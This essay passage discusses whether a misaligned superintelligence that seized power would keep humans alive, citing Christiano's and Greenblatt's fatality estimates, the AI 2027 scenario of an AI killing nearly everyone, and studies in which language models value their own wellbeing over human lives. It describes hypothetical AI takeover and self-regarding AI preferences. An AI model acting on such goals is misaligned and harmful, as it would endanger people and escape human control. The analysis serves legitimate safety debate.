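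Solving the television problem creates a new problem for the hope that a curious AI would keep us. An agent like this might study humans for a long time, because we are far more complicated than a coin. But once it had a good enough model of human life, each new person would be hard to predict but uninformative, like another toss of a fair coin. An AI that counted every unpredictable fact as knowledge would never lose interest in us, but it would have no reason to prefer us to the television. For us to be safe, a curious AI would have to find people more interesting than static, and keep finding them interesting after it understood them. Human curiosity is a bit like this, because we care about the people we are curious about. Getting an AI to share that kind of interest would be about as hard as getting it to share our other values.

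According to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Schmidhuber proposed giving a superintelligence the single goal of finding simple explanations for everything it observes. Science and art both involve finding simple patterns, so he expected such an AI to value humans, who produce both. During a question session at a 2009 conference, Yudkowsky objected that the AI could instead build huge numbers of devices that each generate a long stream of random-looking data from a short number, called a seed, and then reveal the seed. Each device would give the AI a complicated observation followed by a very simple explanation, millions of times faster than talking to scientists and artists would.

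That would seem pointless to a person, but it fits the goal as stated. The example counts against this goal but does not prove that every form of curiosity has such a shortcut. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have one. For instance, an AI that measured interest by complexity might prefer random noise to people.

Schmidhuber does not seem to expect AIs to stay very interested in humans. In a 2017 essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he wrote that some AIs would stay fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but that most would care more about the opportunities in space. In an interview the same year, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in each other, as frogs are in other frogs. He found this reassuring, since people are not very interested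 in ants and have not wiped them out. But being ignored would protect humans only if the AIs did not want what we need to live.

### Evidence about aliens

Even an AI that felt no curiosity might have a practical reason to study humans. If it planned to spread through the galaxy, it might meet aliens or AIs built by aliens, and they could be the most dangerous thing it ever faced. Humanity is the only known example of a civilization that has built AI. Even an AI that wanted only more gold atoms would want to know what kinds of rivals to expect, so it might preserve the evidence of how it came to exist.

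This argument is stronger than it may look because it does not require the AI to share any human values. The stakes are high, the AI has only one example to learn from, and it might be unable to recover any evidence it destroyed. If it could not yet tell which questions would matter later, it would have some reason to keep everything.

Much of what a curious AI would want to learn from humans is about the past, such as how they evolved, formed societies and came to build computers. It could learn most of this from fossils, records and the memories of people alive today. Humans who kept living under a superintelligence would be a poor example of how a civilization develops without one. One more generation of observation might be enough, a short time for an AI that expects to last billions of years. After that, it could learn more by studying other AIs, or by creating new species and watching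 them. If it worried about losing something important, it could store genomes, frozen embryos and brain scans, which would take up less room than cities and farms.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* An AI that cared about its history might preserve our brains, or a digital record of how our atoms were arranged, without keeping any living people. It might sometimes run the records as simulations. If those simulations were conscious, people would survive in a sense, but the AI would decide what happened to them and when the simulations ended. An AI that wanted to understand history would also have a reason to simulate plagues and wars.

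The most plausible story Yudkowsky and Soares know of in which humans live on after superintelligence begins with the AI killing everyone but keeping a record of them. Far out in space, it meets aliens who want to buy a copy, and they run the humans in a kind of digital zoo for their own purposes. It would then be debatable whether everyone had technically died.

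## If an AI cared about humans a little, what life would it give them?

Christiano's point that even a tiny preference could save us is the best argument that humans might survive a misaligned superintelligence. A tiny preference here means that the AI values humans very slightly for their own sake, enough to spend perhaps a billionth of its resources on them. In his comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI could gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone.

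A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, which people spend without noticing. Christiano thought humanity would willingly spend far more than that to preserve the environment, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods it is fairly sure do not exist. He saw no reason to be confident that an AI would have no such concern for the civilization that built it.

Keeping humans alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying it. Factories growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by about a month. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets off later can reach slightly fewer of them. But this happens over billions of years, and ten billion years is about 120 billion months, so a delay of one month would lose the AI very little.

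Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between AIs, because one that grew a few days faster than its rivals might end up with a much larger share of everything. A weak AI might also kill people to carry out a threat or because it had no safer way to win, and an AI might do so just because it was in a hurry. He thought all of these were more likely than an AI killing people because it didn't care about them at all. An AI at war could be fond of humans and still kill them.

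### Greenblatt's numbers

In a comment on the same post, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a one in three chance that it would kill everyone. He later edited the comment to say that about 20 percent was more reasonable for killing more than 99 percent, and 40 percent for killing more than half.

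He explained his reasoning in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he described as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thought it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20 percent likely that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that an AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough. A small motive could fail if the AI were too impatient to wait a month, if several AIs were racing each other, or if the AI never acted on such a small priority. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, he estimated a 25 percent chance of extinction and expected about half of all people to die.

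If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, Greenblatt would count them as dead, because the people who existed before would be gone. His survival figures therefore already exclude some of the worst ways of being a pet.

He has since become less optimistic. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity from about 25 percent to 35 percent. He also gave only a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on us. Another reader put the chance that AIs would have even a slight motive of this kind at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Nobody has data on AI takeovers, so these numbers are mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

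### Peaches and apples

One commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside one percent for apples. Similarly, an AI could like having humans around and still prefer whatever it could do with another galaxy.

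Even a billionth of the reachable universe is a lot for an AI to give up. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, so a billionth is four galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, an AI that traded people for stars at a fixed rate would have to value each of eight billion people at 50 stars to give up that much. If sparing us required only a trillionth, it would have to value each person at a twentieth of a star.

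Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would spend a small share of its wealth to keep us alive, however rich it became. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get an extra galaxy. I think he is right, but more because people are reluctant to kill than because they like humanity. The hope is stronger if an AI picks up that reluctance than if it merely likes us.

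Even an AI that didn't care about humans might keep us to sell to someone else, such as aliens who want a digital zoo. Soares told Christiano that this was plausible, and that he could not rule out with high confidence that humanity would get some small future. There could be many alien civilizations, and only one would have to want a human zoo, so the AI might find a buyer even if each civilization were no likelier than the AI itself to want one.

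Greenblatt gave this kind of incentive a 75 percent chance of being large enough, if the AI cared about such deals and nobody offered it more for something else. He included acausal trade, in which two parties who never meet each do what the other would want because each can predict the other. But the AI might gain more by storing human minds than by keeping people alive. One commenter noted that it could offer a stored copy both to aliens who wanted to rescue us and to curious zookeepers, and let them bid against each other.

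### The right kind of care

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that cared about humans a little would give them a good life. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that the AI would have to care about us in exactly the right way. They imagine an AI with millions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", that spends a billionth of the universe on that preference.

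An AI that cared about humans a little could satisfy that preference in many ways, not all of them good for us. It could grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It could keep people apart so they couldn't hurt each other, or govern them forever by the values of the 2020s. It could put everyone in a simulation and leave them alone, and the first person to master the controls might become a permanent dictator. It could also decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals.

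Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They also expect the AI's other preferences to interfere, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them first. Similarly, many people who love nature would happily remove the parasites that eat animals alive.

An AI that respected what existing people wanted would be less likely to edit them. Greenblatt thinks such respect could plausibly arise without much deliberate effort, since humans have some of it. Another commenter tested the idea by imagining conscious aliens whose conventional morality says the best future is for everyone, including their children, to be turned into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force, even if the aliens objected. An AI might likewise respect most human wishes but overrule the ones it found monstrous, and we don't know which those would be.

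### Dogs and wolves

Dogs show what can happen to an animal whose owners like it. There are probably between 700 million and a billion dogs, but only 200,000 to 250,000 wolves. Most dogs roam freely and live partly on scraps, so affection explains only some of their success. Still, living with humans was about the best way for an ancient wolf to have many descendants.

Some of those descendants are in poor health. In 2010 Katy Evans and Vicki Adams reported on a British survey in which 86 percent of bulldog litters were born by caesarean. Bulldog puppies have large heads and their mothers have narrow hips, because breeders liked that look. Cavalier King Charles spaniels often have skulls too small for their brains, which can cause painful fluid-filled cavities in the spinal cord. When Parker and colleagues scanned Cavaliers with no apparent symptoms in 2011, they found cavities in 25 percent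 of one-year-olds and 70 percent of dogs aged six or more.

The people who bred these dogs mostly loved them, but they also wanted flat faces and small round heads, and bred the dogs to have them. A superintelligence would probably be a better breeder and could avoid the diseases. But even a healthy corgi is very different from a wolf, and healthy humans could likewise end up with whatever bodies and personalities the superintelligence preferred.

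AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and stores scans of the victims' brains. It then fills the Earth with laboratories and data centers. It also creates human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". These creatures sit in something like an office all day, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything.

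The creatures satisfy a drive left over from an earlier AI, Agent-4. The story is fiction, and its writers say they are not particularly attached to it. But it shows how a company could accidentally train an AI to want human approval without training it to care about humans. Such an AI would have no reason to prefer us to creatures that were easier to please.

Steve Wozniak's hope that machines will preserve nature has the same problem. The United States spent decades getting rid of the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, by releasing sterilized flies to mate with the wild ones. Soares thinks that humans who preserved the environment might eventually go much further and remove the suffering of wild animals, leaving only a facsimile of nature. If a machine preserved humans as part of nature, it might get rid of our wars, our diets or our desire for children, as we got rid of the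 screwworm.

### How language models weigh human lives

Today's language models provide a little evidence about what an AI might come to care about. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a score μ and a spread σ to each outcome, so that the chance of choosing A over B was

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

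where Φ turns a gap between scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and it rises toward certainty as A pulls ahead.

Larger models gave more consistent answers, and some of their preferences were ugly. The researchers calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The calculation assumes that value grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from ten to a hundred. A fairly small difference in scores can therefore produce a large exchange rate.

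These rates are also unstable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to five models, either plainly or as part of a task such as writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. The broad order of preferences hardly changed, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog script, and for none in the other settings.

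All of these choices were hypothetical, and stated preferences may not match behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a better test for preferences about work, in which models choose a task and then have to do it, but nobody can run that test with human lives. The broad ordering is mildly encouraging, since models seem to absorb some regard for people from human writing. Still, it is weak evidence about what would remain of that regard in a superintelligence that could remake the world, or about whether people could tolerate its idea of helping them.

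### Kind owners

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even if the AI kept humans healthy, unaltered and happy, the result would be a disaster. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He starts from Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which people who are left alone can still be unfree if another agent dominates them. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions. A dog with the run of the house, for example, has that freedom only for as long as its owner allows it.

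Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only when this was good for us or only after asking what we want. Citizens can be free under a government because it must justify itself to them and because they can overthrow it if it fails, but humans could not overthrow a superintelligence. Even if it never wanted to hurt us, our safety would depend on what it wanted, and Sparrow thinks we would start trying to please it, as dogs and cats try to please us.

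His argument applies to both aligned and misaligned AI. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to research AI at all, though he admits there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become its pets.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also give us grounds to hope that God does not exist, since a perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices and we could not overthrow him. People who want there to be a God must therefore think that some kinds of domination are acceptable. Parents also dominate their children, and most of us would not want to end that. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilization. An AI that could overrule us would stop the slaughter, but one that could never act against our interests might have to let it happen.

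Luck's examples show that freedom is not the only thing worth having. But they rely on a ruler with very good judgment and excellent motives, and Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would have them. An AI that was misaligned enough to seize power and cared about us only slightly would be unlikely to have them. Unlike children, humans ruled by an AI might also never outgrow their dependence.

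There is a simpler argument for comfortable dependence. Iceland has no army, and several countries could conquer it. Icelanders depend partly on the restraint and protection of others, but most of them would not trade places with people in a poor, dangerous country with a large army. If a superintelligence offered everyone good health, a long life and interesting things to do, many people would reasonably accept some domination in return. Unlike Icelanders, though, humans under a superintelligence might have no allies and no vote.

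*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers another reason for optimism. Farm animals suffer mainly because people want cheap meat, milk and eggs. A mature superintelligence would have no work for us and nothing to extract from us, so if it cared enough to keep us, it would have little reason to keep us in bad conditions. Being useless, which is dangerous when nobody cares about you, would then give us some protection. Humanity would still lose nearly all of the universe, and no human could ever grow to match the AIs in charge.

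### The Culture

The most attractive picture of this life is in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Elon Musk has named as the closest thing to a good future with AI. The Culture is a society of trillions of people, run mostly by vastly intelligent machines called Minds. Its citizens don't need money, live for centuries, change their bodies as they like and can leave whenever they want. They also vote on whether to go to war with an alien empire, and some of the losing side break away.

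Banks knew this would not appeal to everyone. The main character of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies because he hates the idea of people living under machines. In *Excession*, a Mind called Grey Area reads people's thoughts without their permission. The other Minds find this disgusting, so they shun Grey Area and give it an obscene nickname. The humans' privacy depends on the Minds' manners, which is what Sparrow would object to.

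I would still rather live in the Culture than in any country on Earth today, and I suspect many readers would too. A superintelligence would easily have the resources to build it, since a billionth of the reachable universe is four galaxies and Banks fits the whole Culture into part of one. But his Minds care about people much more than a little. They enjoy human company, let people refuse their help, and mostly leave it to humans to change human nature.
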